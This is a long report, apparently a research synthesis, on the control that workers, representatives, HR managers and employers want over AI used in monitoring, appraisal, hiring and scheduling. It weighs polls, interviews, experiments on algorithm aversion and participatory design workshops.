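These workers already have a human decision-maker but no dependable right to contest the system's record. One said that some managers believe an explanation and others respond with a warning. The system wrongly logged another worker as on a break for an hour. That worker attributed the correction to a good relationship with management and said that others might have had trouble. A formal appeal would probably most help workers who lack such a relationship.

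### Monitoring

In the Binder poll, 94% of respondents said workers should know if AI monitors their work. Among respondents with a job, 7% said their employer had disclosed how or when it uses AI to monitor work, and 70% said it had not. Some of the 70% may work for employers that don't use AI monitoring and so have nothing to disclose.

The warehouse interviews suggest that disclosure matters in practice because people can't easily dispute a record if they don't know how it was made. One worker learned about the tracking in his first week, when a manager told him how many packages he had processed and he wondered how the manager knew. He preferred to search online rather than ask. Another assumed that a computer tracked everything, until he moved to a job carrying empty containers and discovered that managers entered that work by hand.

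Many people also want limits. Eurobarometer found that 72% of Europeans think it important to limit automated monitoring and 82% think it important to protect workers' privacy, which was the most popular of the five rules it asked about. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) notes that monitoring technology can increase stress. One warehouse worker objected to a screen at her station that showed her hourly rate all day. Disclosure would not help her, because she already knew what the system measured.

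### Evaluation, pay and the Graz workshops

The most detailed account of what representatives want is *Stakeholder-specific adoption of AI in HRM* (2025), from the University of Graz in Austria. Researchers held three workshops of about two hours each with a group of 12 workers' representatives. Seven were active in a works council and five were training for the role at trade union schools. A union umbrella organisation helped choose them from sectors as different as education and steel processing.

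Seven of them attended the first workshop, in December 2023, which explained what AI can do. In March 2024, eight discussed which uses of AI worried them and what they would require before accepting it. The researchers then searched the literature for measures that might meet those requirements. In June 2024, eight participants ranked the requirements by allocating points and discussed which measures would satisfy them.

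Participants considered personnel selection the most critical use because they feared discrimination and thought AI would miss qualities that don't appear in a CV. Retention and HR analytics, which includes predicting who will leave, appraising performance and setting pay, came second. Training and development came third, and job descriptions and staff departures tied for fourth. On departures, participants worried that AI might send employees attractive job offers from competitors. This stage might have ranked higher if they had discussed automated dismissal instead. The study's eight stages of employment did not include shift planning.

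For appraisals, the representatives mainly wanted influence over the criteria. They feared that the software would judge people on arbitrary variables if nobody defined the criteria in advance, and that it would measure whatever could be quantified and miss individual circumstances. One participant objected to the system searching the internet for information about an employee. Another wanted a works council agreement to specify the data sources, the purpose and the basis for decisions, and said there would be no AI without one. The study covers pay only as part of the wider appraisal stage, so it can't show whether people want more control over pay than over performance scores.

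The researchers divided the requirements into organisational and technical ones, and the representatives ranked the two groups separately. In this study, "control" means continuously checking that the system is accurate and keeping track of what it does, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere in the debate. For each requirement, the researchers offered low, medium and high levels of protection, with each level including the ones below it.

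| Requirement and rank | Measure the group favoured | An alternative it passed over |
|---|---|---|
| Control (first, organisational) | Medium: ongoing monitoring while the system is in use | High: a record of who did what at every step |
| Human oversight (second, organisational) | High: a human who decides when, whether and how to use the system | Low: human approval of each decision |
| Responsibilities (third, organisational) | Medium: rules on who may use the system, with a log of access and actions | High: active monitoring of access and actions |
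| Transparency and explainability (first, technical) | Medium: telling people which variables led to a decision | High: explaining what would have changed the result |
| Lawful AI (joint second, technical) | High: agreements that go beyond the law | Medium: regular audits and checks against legal standards |
| Data security (joint second, technical) | High: separate certification by an outside body | Medium: an internal audit |

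The group chose the highest level when that level gave power to a person, to the parties to an agreement or to an outside certifier. When the highest level mainly produced more information, the group settled for the middle one. Two participants gave practical reasons for settling, saying that nobody would look at a complete record of every step and that active monitoring would produce data nobody reads.

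The representatives wanted much stronger human oversight than was demanded in the AFL-CIO poll. The lowest level they could choose was having a person authorise each decision, and they wanted someone who could also decide not to use the system. One participant suggested that people should re-examine a sample of negative decisions, perhaps in a committee. The representatives also doubted that HR staff would question the software's recommendations, or that employers under cost pressure would make sure they did.

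These were majority views, but some participants thought human control at the decision stage was enough, and one expected regular audits to be sufficient because the EU's AI Act already contains many precautions. Some did not want the tightest restrictions because they worried that company agreements would block useful functions that the law allows. Another participant had a works council agreement but could not always check whether the employer followed it. The group favoured outside bodies because of this concern, and one participant said there was "too much in-house cheating" to do without external certification.

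The study had only 12 participants, so it can't show how common these views are among representatives, let alone among the employees they represent. The group may have been unusually critical because unions were involved in choosing the participants and the Chamber of Labour Styria, which represents employees, provided funding. Group discussion can also hide disagreement, and participants judged measures that the researchers had selected. Austrians may also want more control than other Europeans. In Eurobarometer, 85% of Austrians supported involving workers in new technology and 85% supported banning fully automated decisions, compared with 77% and 74% across the EU.

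### Targets, tasks and shifts

In June 2026, 67% of working and job-seeking Americans expected workplace AI to make the worker experience worse by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on people to be productive, according to Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026). Another 30% chose the alternative, that AI would free up time and help with harder tasks. The survey question didn't cover what control people wanted, and it combined job losses with pressure, so the two worries can't be separated. Ipsos used a probability sample of 1,533 people in the labour force, which makes the survey a better guide to workers' mood than a poll of voters. The Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive policy group, sponsored it.

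In the warehouse study, an Amazon worker's "rate" is the number of tasks completed per hour, and workers who miss the required rate can be disciplined or dismissed. Staff posting online mentioned a standard for newly hired pickers, who fetch goods from storage, of over 200 items an hour (one every 18 seconds), and 420 in peak season (one every 8 or 9 seconds). One interviewee said that managers treated even 99.6% of the required rate as underperformance unless they accepted the worker's excuse.

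Most of the complaints are about how the rate works. It doesn't account for whether an item is large and awkward or small, or for switching between tasks. When a conveyor stops, the system may count the delay against the worker. One interviewee wanted Amazon to reward people for handling difficult items. He was asking for different criteria, which neither a human decision-maker nor a ban on the software would give him.

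Workers' "tricks" for beating the system are further evidence of what they want. Pickers who get a route with long walks log out, wait five minutes for the system to give it to someone else, and hope for a better one. One worker prints the barcodes for shelves and items and scans them in one place instead of walking back and forth. Another asks a friend at the next station to scan an item for him so that a short absence doesn't count as time off task. These workers want to choose the order and method of their work, and to stop for a few minutes when they need to. Because they can be fired if caught, their tricks are stronger evidence than survey answers.

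A trick can also leave a colleague with the long route, so individual freedom over tasks doesn't make the allocation fair. Cheon and Erickson compare the tricks to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory. Workers there competed to beat a quota, which gave them satisfaction and some autonomy, but they also accepted the quota's rules and raised the firm's output. An employer therefore can't assume that staff who skilfully meet their targets think the targets are reasonable.

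There is much less evidence on shifts. The Graz representatives wanted people to put teams together because they thought it took human experience to foresee which groups would have problems. Digital Watch mentions concerns about scheduling systems that employers introduce without consent, which suggests that employees want a say before a system starts. Neither source shows how many employees would rather choose their own hours through self-scheduling software than have a fairer manager set them.

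The interviews also have limits. Cheon and Erickson recruited participants from the online groups, and people who join a group to discuss their rate may be unusually worried about it. Of the 16 participants, 13 were in their twenties. The online observation ended in June 2022, and Amazon may have changed its systems since.

### When the manager seems less fair than the algorithm

One Graz participant thought "a computer would probably be more objective" than a person in choosing staff, even though the group as a whole considered choosing staff the most critical use of AI.

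Some warehouse workers also blamed managers more than the technology. One said certain managers abused the tracking system to give people a hard time, which was not necessarily a technology problem. Another described managers editing workers' activity records to hide hours that would make the managers' own figures look bad. Cheon and Erickson conclude that managers are the main source of unpredictability for these workers. They contrast this with earlier research on ride-hailing drivers, who felt they had more control over people than over machines.

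Many of the warehouse workers wanted most to be treated as people instead of numbers, not necessarily to get rid of their managers. One hoped for more understanding managers and HR staff. Cheon and Erickson also cite research on platform work in which workers without a human manager felt more autonomous but risked becoming more dependent on the platform. A worker with an arbitrary manager might reasonably want fixed rules for the data and a person to deal with exceptions.

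Tandon, Dhir and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Duality of Perceptions*, analysed written answers from 58 HR professionals in the United Kingdom and the United States. The respondents were both averse to algorithmic HR management and appreciative of it, an outlook Tandon and colleagues call cautiously fearful. They coped with their fears by embracing the software, avoiding it or working alongside it. The software changes their own jobs, but they are also likely to use it on other people, so their ambivalence is weak evidence of how those other people feel.

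### Why a final human signature doesn't change the pace

One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said that breaks count towards the rate, so workers have to make up the time. Suppose a picker has a target of 200 items an hour and takes a 15-minute break during a four-hour stretch. She would need to pick 800 items in three and three-quarter hours, or about 213 an hour. If she picked 200 an hour while working, she would reach 750, or 94% of the target.

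Suppose a manager has to sign every warning. If a conveyor jammed, he can excuse the worker. If nothing went wrong, her record is accurate and she is below target, so a conscientious manager who follows the policy has no reason to refuse to sign. But she objects to counting the break, and someone else made that decision long before the warning reached him.

The signature also does nothing for workers who meet the target. A colleague who makes up the 15 minutes by rushing may object to the pace just as strongly, but she gets no warning for a manager to review. Most of the system's instructions also take effect without review. Nobody approves each route or item, and the worker has already walked the routes by the time a manager looks at the day's figures.

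Managers may also be under pressure from the same numbers. One interviewee who had helped run the picking process admitted that on busy days she forgot to balance people's tasks and sent someone picking for ten hours. She had been managed by the system herself and still found it easy to treat others as numbers.

Schedules raise the same problem. If head office has budgeted for too few staff, having a manager approve the rota won't prevent short-handed shifts. To change the pace or the staffing, employees need influence over the target, the formula or the budget before the system applies them. The closest item in the Binder poll is a say in how workplace technology is designed and developed, which 85% supported.

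## What control do employers, HR managers and recruiters want to keep?

Employees can influence a target or a staffing budget only if the employer gives them a say, and people on the employer's side want different things. The firm wants software that saves money, treats similar cases alike and keeps it out of legal trouble. The HR department has to answer for the result and wants its professional judgement to count. The recruiter or line manager wants room to make exceptions for unusual cases. These wishes can conflict over a single application. If a recruiter interviews someone despite a low score because a career break explains it, HR may call that good judgement, while the firm may worry that another applicant with the same score got no interview.

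Few studies include firms' owners or top executives. Most of the evidence comes from HR and mid-level managers, who often speak for the firm as well as themselves.

### What the firm wants

For *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?*, Kalff and Simbeck (2026) surveyed 410 HR managers in Germany in February 2025. They also interviewed 14 people who develop, use, advise on or campaign about HR software, and held three group discussions with works council representatives and their advisers. The Hans Böckler Foundation, which has close ties to the German trade unions, funded the research.

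The HR managers mostly ranked efficiency, lower costs and smoother processes highest among their organisations' reasons for using AI. They ranked aims such as developing staff or basing decisions on better evidence lower. The head of HR at a software company said a chatbot had taken over work that clerks used to do with lists and spreadsheets. The clerks' jobs had disappeared, and the head of HR did not think this was regrettable.

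These are HR managers' accounts of their employers' motives, and they may overstate how much employers care about savings. But in all six countries in the OECD survey, cost was also the main reason for not adopting algorithmic management. Staff resistance came second and concern for workers third in the European countries and Japan, while a lack of skills came second in the United States.

Screening software also saves more when more people apply. Some German firms hesitate to use ranking or filtering software because they already struggle to find qualified applicants and don't want to lose any to a filter.

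Firms also want to choose and configure their tools without asking anyone. Some of Kalff and Simbeck's interviewees said organisations pick simple chatbots or text generators to avoid the duties that EU law attaches to software for screening candidates. A consultant who advises employee representatives said global companies increasingly move HR functions to affiliates or service centres abroad, so the local works council has no say over them. Vendors and employers can also play down the AI in a product to avoid the council's scrutiny.

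The interviews can't show how many firms do this, and the consultant probably sees more disputes than smooth introductions. Avoiding a rule can also benefit employees. One developer of shift-planning software forecasts demand from aggregate figures, such as the number of patients or shoppers, so that its forecasts need no personal data. The developer avoids some legal duties, and less data is collected about employees.

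### What HR managers want to keep

HR managers in the German study welcomed relief from repetitive work but wanted to keep the final decision. They typically favoured using AI for preliminary screening or recommendations. Many admitted they knew little about the technology, and they worried about opaque systems, biased data and legal liability. Kalff and Simbeck suggest that HR managers may want a human in the loop because they think it wrong for a machine to decide about people, or because they think the law requires a human.

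The two reasons could lead to different arrangements. Someone who objects to machines judging people should also object to a filter that removes 370 of 400 applicants before a recruiter sees them, while someone who mainly wants legal protection might accept the filter as long as a person approves the hire. The phrase "preliminary screening" could describe either arrangement.

HR staff also use AI that their employer doesn't control. Of the 410 HR managers, 183 (45%) reported using AI tools informally, regardless of company policy or whether the company provided its own tools. A firm can hardly check a summary of an applicant's CV if it doesn't know that someone used a chatbot on a personal phone to write it.

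Most American hiring managers also want people involved in decisions about staff. Express Employment Professionals' *Express Survey Finds AI’s Real Workplace Debate Is No Longer Whether to Use It* (2026) reports a November 2025 Harris Poll of 1,002 hiring decision-makers. Of these, 79% wanted to keep people involved in reviewing applications and selecting candidates for interviews, 79% in performance reviews, 81% in handling disputes and 76% in deciding whom to lay off. Nearly four in five said their company already used AI.

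The sponsor is a staffing company, so it has a commercial interest in saying that employers still need people. The question is also vague, because a person is "involved" in layoffs whether she draws up the list or signs one that the software produced. On all six tasks for which the company published both groups' answers, hiring managers were 5 to 10 percentage points more likely than job seekers to want people involved. For layoffs, 71% of job seekers wanted this. Hiring managers may understand better what can go wrong, but they were also being asked whether software should take over parts of their own job.

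That second motive is clearer in Switzerland. For *Why Do Swiss HR Departments Dislike Algorithms in Their Recruitment Process?*, Revillod (2024) surveyed 324 HR professionals between November 2022 and March 2023. He measured how strongly they preferred human hiring decisions to algorithmic ones, and used a statistical model to find which other attitudes were associated with that preference.

The strongest predictor of aversion to hiring algorithms was a negative attitude to AI in general, with a coefficient of 0.41. With the other factors held constant, a negative attitude one standard deviation stronger went with aversion 0.41 standard deviations higher. That link is unsurprising, and the next three predictors show more about what HR professionals want to protect: expecting AI to cause them stress (0.18), fearing that it would stop them from learning and developing (0.18), and feeling threatened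 by it (0.17). Privacy concerns had a much weaker link to aversion (0.07), and age, gender, seniority and time with the organisation had no significant link.

HR professionals may want to keep hiring decisions partly because making them is how they learn to hire. Fear of losing that experience significantly predicted aversion to algorithms in the public sector but not in the private sector, where feeling threatened did. Each group had only about 155 people, so the contrast is tentative. About 11% of the people invited took part, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. The model explains why some respondents were more averse than others, but it doesn't estimate how many would refuse to use an algorithm.

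But HR departments also face pressure to rely on AI. Berg and Johnston argue that HR has long had to prove its worth to colleagues who see it as an administrative service, and that data and AI look like a way to do so. They think this has made the profession too trusting of both. HR staff often lack training in what to ask of the data or how to interpret the results, and much of the software comes as an add-on to a system the firm already has. An HR department can therefore insist on making the final decision and still be poorly equipped to make it.

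### What managers told the OECD

The managers in the OECD survey are closer to the daily use of these tools. Among those who use them, 60% said the software improved the quality of their decisions. They attributed this to more information, faster decisions and more autonomy.

Managers may gain autonomy from software that automates their tasks because they can see the figures on their own screens instead of waiting for another department to supply them. Their staff don't necessarily gain autonomy too. For example, a tool that lets a manager rearrange everyone's shifts in a minute gives her more control but may leave her staff with less.

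Yet nearly two-thirds of managers who use the tools had noticed at least one problem with them. Managers most often cited unclear accountability when a decision turns out to be wrong (28%), while 27% cited trouble following the software's logic and 27% cited inadequate protection of workers' health. Since 60% reported better decisions, at least about a quarter of all users must have reported both better decisions and a problem.

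Managers who worry about accountability may want different kinds of control. One who expects to be blamed for a bad recommendation may want the power to override it, while another may prefer a fixed rule because she can then say she followed it. The OECD didn't ask managers which they preferred, so their concern about accountability doesn't show which kind of control they want.

Managers also disagree about whether the software reduces bias in decisions. Those in the United States commonly believe it does, while those in Europe and Japan are more likely to see no effect or an increase. The United States also has the largest share of managers reporting problems, which the OECD links to how many tools American firms use and to their heavier use of monitoring and evaluation. All these figures reflect managers' impressions, and a manager who decides faster and with more data may feel that her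 decisions have improved even if they haven't.

### How much discretion people need before they accept an algorithm

Managers who want discretion may not need much of it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016; journal volume 2018) tested this by paying participants for accurate forecasts.

In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real high school students had done on a maths test. They had nine facts about each student and gave their answer as a percentile, the share of test-takers the student outscored. Participants learned that a statistical model could make the same forecasts and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most then chose between using the model and relying on their own forecasts. The researchers varied how far people who chose the model could change its forecasts. A second experiment with 816 people online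 varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Experiment | What participants could do to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | 32% |
| First | Replace up to 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| First | Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Second | Nothing | 47% |
| Second | Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Second | Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
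| Second | Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

Being able to adjust the forecast had a large effect, but the limit on the adjustment hardly mattered. The small differences between limits of 10, 5 and 2 percentiles were not statistically significant. On average, people adjusted forecasts by less than they were allowed to. Those who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5, and those who could move it by up to 2 moved it by 1.3.

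Participants who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts than those who could not. This was because more of them used the model, which made fewer large errors than they did, and not because they were better forecasters. In the first experiment, another group saw every forecast from the model and could change it by any amount. They moved the forecasts by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 4.7 for people who chose to use the model and could move its forecasts by at most 10.

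A third experiment tested whether people would still abandon a model after seeing it make mistakes. Its 818 participants made ten forecasts, learned how well they had done and then chose a method for ten more. People who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, thought better of the model and were more likely to choose it again. Limiting the adjustments left people about as satisfied as not limiting them, and led to better forecasts in the second round.

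Dietvorst and colleagues also found, in a supplementary experiment, that people preferred another person's forecasts when they could modify them, so the wish for some control is not only a reaction to machines.

Recruiters may behave differently from the participants, who were forecasting test scores for a bonus and did not have to answer to rejected applicants or heads of department. A recruiter may also want to change a score for reasons other than accuracy, such as giving someone a second chance. But if the result does apply to recruiters, employers might win their acceptance by letting them move each score by two points and changing little else. An adjustment that small would help only applicants who were already close to the cut-off.

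### Letting recruiters write the scoring rule

Employers could instead let recruiters choose how much weight to give each piece of information, then apply those weights to every applicant. Suppose two applicants have scores out of 100 on an ability test, a conscientiousness test and an interview. The firm's rule weights these scores at 50%, 30% and 20%, because those weights best predicted how past hires performed. The recruiter trusts interviews more, so she sets the weights at 30%, 20% and 50%.

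| Applicant | Ability | Conscientiousness | Interview | Firm's rule | Recruiter's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 80 | 70 | 50 | 71 | 63 |
| Jonas | 60 | 60 | 90 | 66 | 75 |

Mira ranks first under the firm's rule, and Jonas under the recruiter's. If interviews predict performance as poorly as the firm's data suggest, the recruiter's rule will lead to the wrong choice more often. But it treats everyone the same way. Without a rule, the recruiter might be charmed by Jonas's interview on Monday, then reject Lena, who has the same three scores, on Thursday because the ability test worries her that day.

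The recruiter could also start from the firm's scores and adjust them. If she can move each score by up to 2 points, the closest she can bring the two candidates is 69 to 68, with Mira still ahead. If she can move each by up to 5, she can put Jonas first. The size of the limit therefore determines whether her opinion can change who gets the job, even though it made almost no difference to people's acceptance of the model.

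*The effects of autonomy in mechanical prediction on perceived stakeholder perceptions* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2022) compared these arrangements in an experiment with 269 people who had made hiring decisions. Each person predicted job performance 40 times, using the same three kinds of information as in the example. Some combined the information in their heads, some adjusted the result of a prescribed rule, some chose their own percentage weights, and some had to use the prescribed rule unchanged.

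The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and actual performance, where 0 means the predictions are useless and 1 means they are perfect. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the number of times out of 100 that the method would pick the better performer from two random applicants. This conversion is rough and assumes that predictions and performance both follow a bell curve.

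| How people made the prediction | Correlation with performance | Better of two applicants picked, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| In their heads | 0.16 | 55 |
| Adjusting a prescribed rule | 0.28 | 59 |
| Using their own rule | 0.31 | 60 |
| Using the prescribed rule unchanged | 0.36 | 62 |

By this measure, letting people write their own rule leads to about 2 fewer correct choices in 100 than the prescribed rule, and about 5 more than unaided judgement. Most of the benefit seems to come from applying the same weights every time, even if they aren't the best ones. The prescribed rule would still pick the worse performer 38 times out of 100. Recruiters who distrust it are right that it makes many mistakes, but they can't reliably tell which cases it gets wrong.

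Compared with people who had to follow the prescribed rule, those with some autonomy also expected others to credit them with more personal control (by 0.96 standard deviations) and more competence (by 0.77). This matters because people who make hiring decisions may avoid algorithms for fear of looking less valuable. But autonomy had no clear effect on their fear of being replaced by technology, and its effect on their intention to use the procedure was small and uncertain.

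*The autonomy‐validity dilemma in mechanical prediction procedures* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence on preferences. Across two studies, 342 participants used real university application data to predict students' first-year grades and their chance of dropping out. They preferred procedures that let them choose the weights or adjust the predictions of the best available model. These procedures were generally slightly more accurate than unaided judgement, but the gain was smaller than in the hiring experiment.

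Telling participants how well each piece of information predicted success made a slight difference, but only for those who chose weights. Someone who learns that interviews predict little can reduce their weight once for all applicants, whereas someone who judges each case separately has to remember the lesson each time. Neumann, summarising his doctoral research, adds that training people in evidence-based decisions had only a short-lived effect, while giving them autonomy improved their attitudes and decisions.

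These experiments used a few scores and a simple formula. Choosing weights is harder when a system uses hundreds of features of a CV or a video, and a recruiter may not know what most of them mean.

### The employers' case against broad control duties

Employers can use these findings to argue against rules that require a human to review every decision. A recruiter who spends five minutes on each of 370 automated rejections needs about 31 hours for one vacancy, and the best applicants may accept other offers while they wait. A small firm may decide the software isn't worth buying. Other firms may switch to tools that fall outside the rules, as some German organisations already do.

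Accuracy is a harder problem for supporters of human control. If unaided judgement correlates with job performance at 0.16 and a good rule at 0.36, a reviewer who departs freely from the rule will probably make decisions worse on average. She may also treat applicants with identical scores differently, which is unfair to those she reviews on a bad day. The OECD notes that workers may also benefit from more consistent and objective decisions.

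But the experiments compared people with a good rule, and an employer can't assume that the system it bought uses one. Berg and Johnston argue that HR systems often have crude objectives, use poor or unsuitable data and work in ways that users can't inspect. Off-the-shelf products may have been trained on general data that has little connection to the firm's own jobs. Consistency is not an advantage in a faulty filter, because an inconsistent recruiter would let through some of the applicants whom the filter always rejects.

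The savings are also uncertain. Berg and Johnston cite a 2023 survey by the consultancy ISG, in which fewer than half of the large organisations that had invested in HR technology, including AI, said it had produced business value. An employer that objects to the cost of human control should therefore show how much the software saves after subtracting the cost of wrongly rejecting good applicants.

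How much time and accuracy employers lose by keeping control also depends on where in the process people exercise it. Correcting a criterion once, such as which engineering degrees count, takes far less time than reviewing 370 rejections. Recruiters who set the weights, or who make small adjustments to a sound rule, can keep some discretion and still predict better than they would unaided. The employers' objections are much stronger against unlimited discretion in every case than against a say over the criteria.

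Some employers, however, most want to keep control over the criteria. The companies that move HR functions out of a works council's reach avoid negotiating how a system will treat everyone. The time that negotiations take might explain this, but concern about inconsistent human judgement can't, because a negotiated rule is as consistent as any other.

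## How are these preferences gathered, and how far can each method be trusted?

Employers that want less human control over HR AI and unions that want more can both find polls that support them. Poll results depend on who answers, which options they are given and whether their answers have consequences for them. Researchers mainly use five methods to study what people want, and these tend to produce different kinds of error.

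| Method | What it asks of people | What it can show about control | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | Pick an answer to a fixed question | How many people favour a rule | Wording and careless answers shift the result |
| Conjoint experiment | Choose between described systems | Which features make a system more attractive | Features have no cost, and the researchers choose the list |
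| Observed choice | Choose when the choice has consequences | What people do with the options they have | Convenience or need looks like approval |
| Interviews and focus groups | Describe experiences and give reasons | Why people want control, and forms of it that nobody had listed | A few self-selected people seem to speak for everyone |
| Participatory design workshop | Argue over a design and try to agree on one | Where groups' wishes conflict and what compromises they would accept | Experts or managers steer the agreement |

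### Two opposite results from one company

Two polls by Resume Now, an American company that sells CV-writing software, seem to contradict each other. In its *AI Agenda Report* (2026), 63% of workers said AI should not be involved at all in hiring or promotion decisions. In its *RoboBossing Report* (2025), 73% supported AI having a say in major company decisions, including hiring and layoffs.

Neither report prints its questions in full. The closest wording to the 2026 poll's questions is in the press release, which appears in Trade and Industry Development's *59% of Workers Expect Employers to Use AI to Cut Jobs* (2026).

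| | 2026 poll | 2025 poll |
|---|---|---|
| Question, as reported | Whether workers would trust AI "to decide who gets hired or promoted" | Whether workers support AI "having a say in major company decisions like hiring, layoffs, and budgeting" |
| Answers | AI not involved at all: 63%; involved only with human oversight: 28%; trust AI more than managers: 9% | Support: 73%; other answers not published |
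| Sample | 1,003 employed US adults, through the survey platform Pollfish, in April 2026 | 968 US workers on 18 June 2025; panel not named |
| Make-up of the sample | 67% women | Not published |

The largest difference in wording is that the 2025 question was about giving AI a say, while the 2026 question was about trusting it to decide. Someone who wants a manager to decide with the AI's advice, the most popular arrangement in the Swiss survey, could support the first and reject the second without changing her mind. The 2026 poll did include an answer that would suit her, AI with human oversight, but only after the question about trusting AI to decide.

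The 2025 question also combined three decisions, so a worker who would welcome AI in budgeting but not in layoffs had to give one answer for both. Two other results differ even more. In 2025, 55% believed AI could make better promotion decisions than humans, while in 2026 only 9% said they would trust AI more than managers with hiring and promotion. People can agree that software could do better more easily than they can trust it with their own promotion.

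News coverage made the contradiction look sharper. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported that 73% supported "using AI in decisions related to hiring, firing and budgeting". This wording omits that AI would only have a say, so readers could easily think that most workers would let it decide.

Two polls taken ten months apart with different samples can't isolate the effect of wording. A researcher would need to assign the two questions at random within one survey. Workday, which sells HR software, came closer by asking about two roles for AI in the same survey, so a difference between samples can't explain any gap in the answers. Estrada (2025), writing in a Fortune newsletter that Workday sponsors, reports that 75% of workers were comfortable working with AI agents, but only 30% with being managed by one.

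*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) proposes that the term researchers use for a system affects how people judge it. Among its examples, one study of promotion decisions described a "computer system" or a "predictive model", while studies of medical decisions used terms such as "a computer program" and "a well-trained algorithm". A meta-analysis that combines such studies may be combining reactions to quite different things.

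### Who answered, and who paid for the poll

The 2025 sample looks unusual. According to Resume Now, 94% of respondents said their current job involved some form of AI monitoring. Resume Now's *AI Trends for 2026 Report*, a summary of eight of its polls, says that 97% of workers in one poll had asked ChatGPT for advice instead of their manager. That poll had the same sample size and date (968 workers, 18 June 2025), so it was apparently the same survey. Yet when Rutgers surveyed American adults a year later, only 72% had used any major AI tool. The 97% figure is hard to believe, even though workers probably use AI more than retired people do. The panel may have consisted largely of keen ChatGPT users, or of people who tend to answer yes.

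Bogus respondents are common in online polls that anyone can join. According to Pew Research Center, the rewards encourage some people to complete as many surveys as possible without trying to answer truthfully. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a Pew test with 11,114 respondents. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% said yes to at least one of four things that almost certainly weren't true of them. In an earlier Pew study, 8% of respondents in opt-in polls answered yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, compared with 1% to 2% in panels recruited by random sampling.

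People who say yes automatically would raise the 2025 figure of 73%, but they probably don't explain the whole gap between it and the 37% who accepted some AI involvement in 2026. If true support in 2025 had also been 37%, about 57% of the sample would have had to say yes automatically to produce 73%. Careless answers may also have inflated the 2026 share choosing "not involved at all", because inattentive people tend to pick options near the top of a list. Resume Now lists that option first, though it doesn't say whether respondents saw the answers in that order.

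Asking people to identify themselves is a poor remedy. When Mercer kept only respondents whose names and addresses matched a voter register, the share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions rose from 7% to 12%. Many careful respondents had declined to give their details. An employer that requires names in a staff survey may lose careful respondents in the same way, and staff also have to worry about what their manager will think.

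Resume Now sells an AI résumé builder and advertises it in both reports. It has more reason to publish findings that newspapers will repeat than to favour one answer, since both fear of AI and enthusiasm for it can bring job seekers to its website. *AI isn't replacing human decision-making at work just yet* (Goforth, 2026) reports a third Resume Now poll, in which 72% of workers said they would side with a co-worker over AI if the two disagreed. In the 2025 survey, 72% had also said that ChatGPT gives better advice, apparently meaning better than their manager's.

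Neither the 63% nor the 73% is a good estimate of what American workers want. The 63% is closer to the Rutgers survey, in which about half of adults wanted no AI in decisions such as hiring. The 73% comes from a more unusual sample and a vaguer question, and most of the people it counts could still want a human to decide.

### What experiments and real choices leave out

A conjoint experiment handles wording better because the same people respond to both "AI decides" and "AI suggests". But it measures only the features the researchers include. Wang and colleagues varied six features, and none concerned what the hiring system should count as a good applicant, so their results can't show whether job seekers would value different criteria more than having a human decide.

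Observed choices have a similar limit because the employer sets the options, and one may be more convenient. Researchers could test how much convenience mattered in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment by offering the human and AI interviews at the same time. If fewer people then chose the AI, convenience would explain part of its popularity.

Interviews can uncover wishes nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. No poll asked warehouse workers whether their target should allow for heavy items, but one worker raised it in an interview with Cheon and Erickson. Sixteen interviews can't show how many other workers agree. It would make sense to interview people first to find out which forms of control they have in mind, then run a conjoint experiment or poll to measure how many others want the same. Most polls on HR AI seem to start with the sponsor's own list of options instead.

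### Fifty people design a performance review

In participatory design workshops, people have to defend their preferences to others who want something else. *Designing Fair AI in Human Resource Management* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) reports on workshops about AI that evaluates employees' performance. Park and colleagues had found in an earlier study that employees wanted transparency, explanations and human involvement, and they held the workshops to learn whether the firm and the people who build such systems would agree to these.

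The 50 participants were 24 employees, 6 employers, 11 HR managers and 9 experts in AI or business. The employees ranged from office and sales staff to construction and logistics workers. Park and colleagues recruited participants through social media and personal contacts and paid them $20 each for a session of 90 to 120 minutes. Participants could choose an individual session or a group of three to five.

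The sessions began with what the researchers call authoritative design, in which participants described the AI that would best serve their own group. They did this first without examples, so that the researchers' ideas wouldn't influence them, and then again after reading four scenarios. In one, cameras warned delivery drivers who yawned or checked their phones. In another, software scored call-centre workers' tone of voice to help set their pay.

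In the next stage, competitive design, participants argued against other groups' demands. The moderator brought these demands from one session to another, so an employee could challenge the employers' position without an employer in the room. In collaborative design, participants then looked for solutions they could all accept and set aside the problems they couldn't solve. They could return to any earlier stage until they reached agreement, a process the researchers call iterative design.

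| Source of tension | What employees wanted | What the other groups argued | What participants proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | A fair process and credit for their own work | HR managers: the firm exists to grow, not to be fair. Experts: nobody can measure fairness in a way everyone accepts | Open discussion from the start and outside audits |
| Accuracy | Accurate results without tracking or sensitive data | HR managers and employers: more monitoring could reward hard workers, but correcting the AI takes time | Leave out sensitive data and let HR correct the results, with informed consent for exceptions |
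| Transparency | The factors, the logic and who can change a result | HR managers and employers: staff would game the system and secrets would leak | Partial disclosure, backed by an outside audit |
| Explanation of results | Detailed reasons for their evaluation | Experts: the reasons may be mere correlations. HR managers: staff would find errors | Experts check explanations before staff see them, and a special department answers questions |
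| Productivity and humane treatment | No constant pressure or surveillance | Some employers: workers need competition and some jobs will disappear | Use AI for repetitive tasks, and plan retraining for people who lose their jobs |

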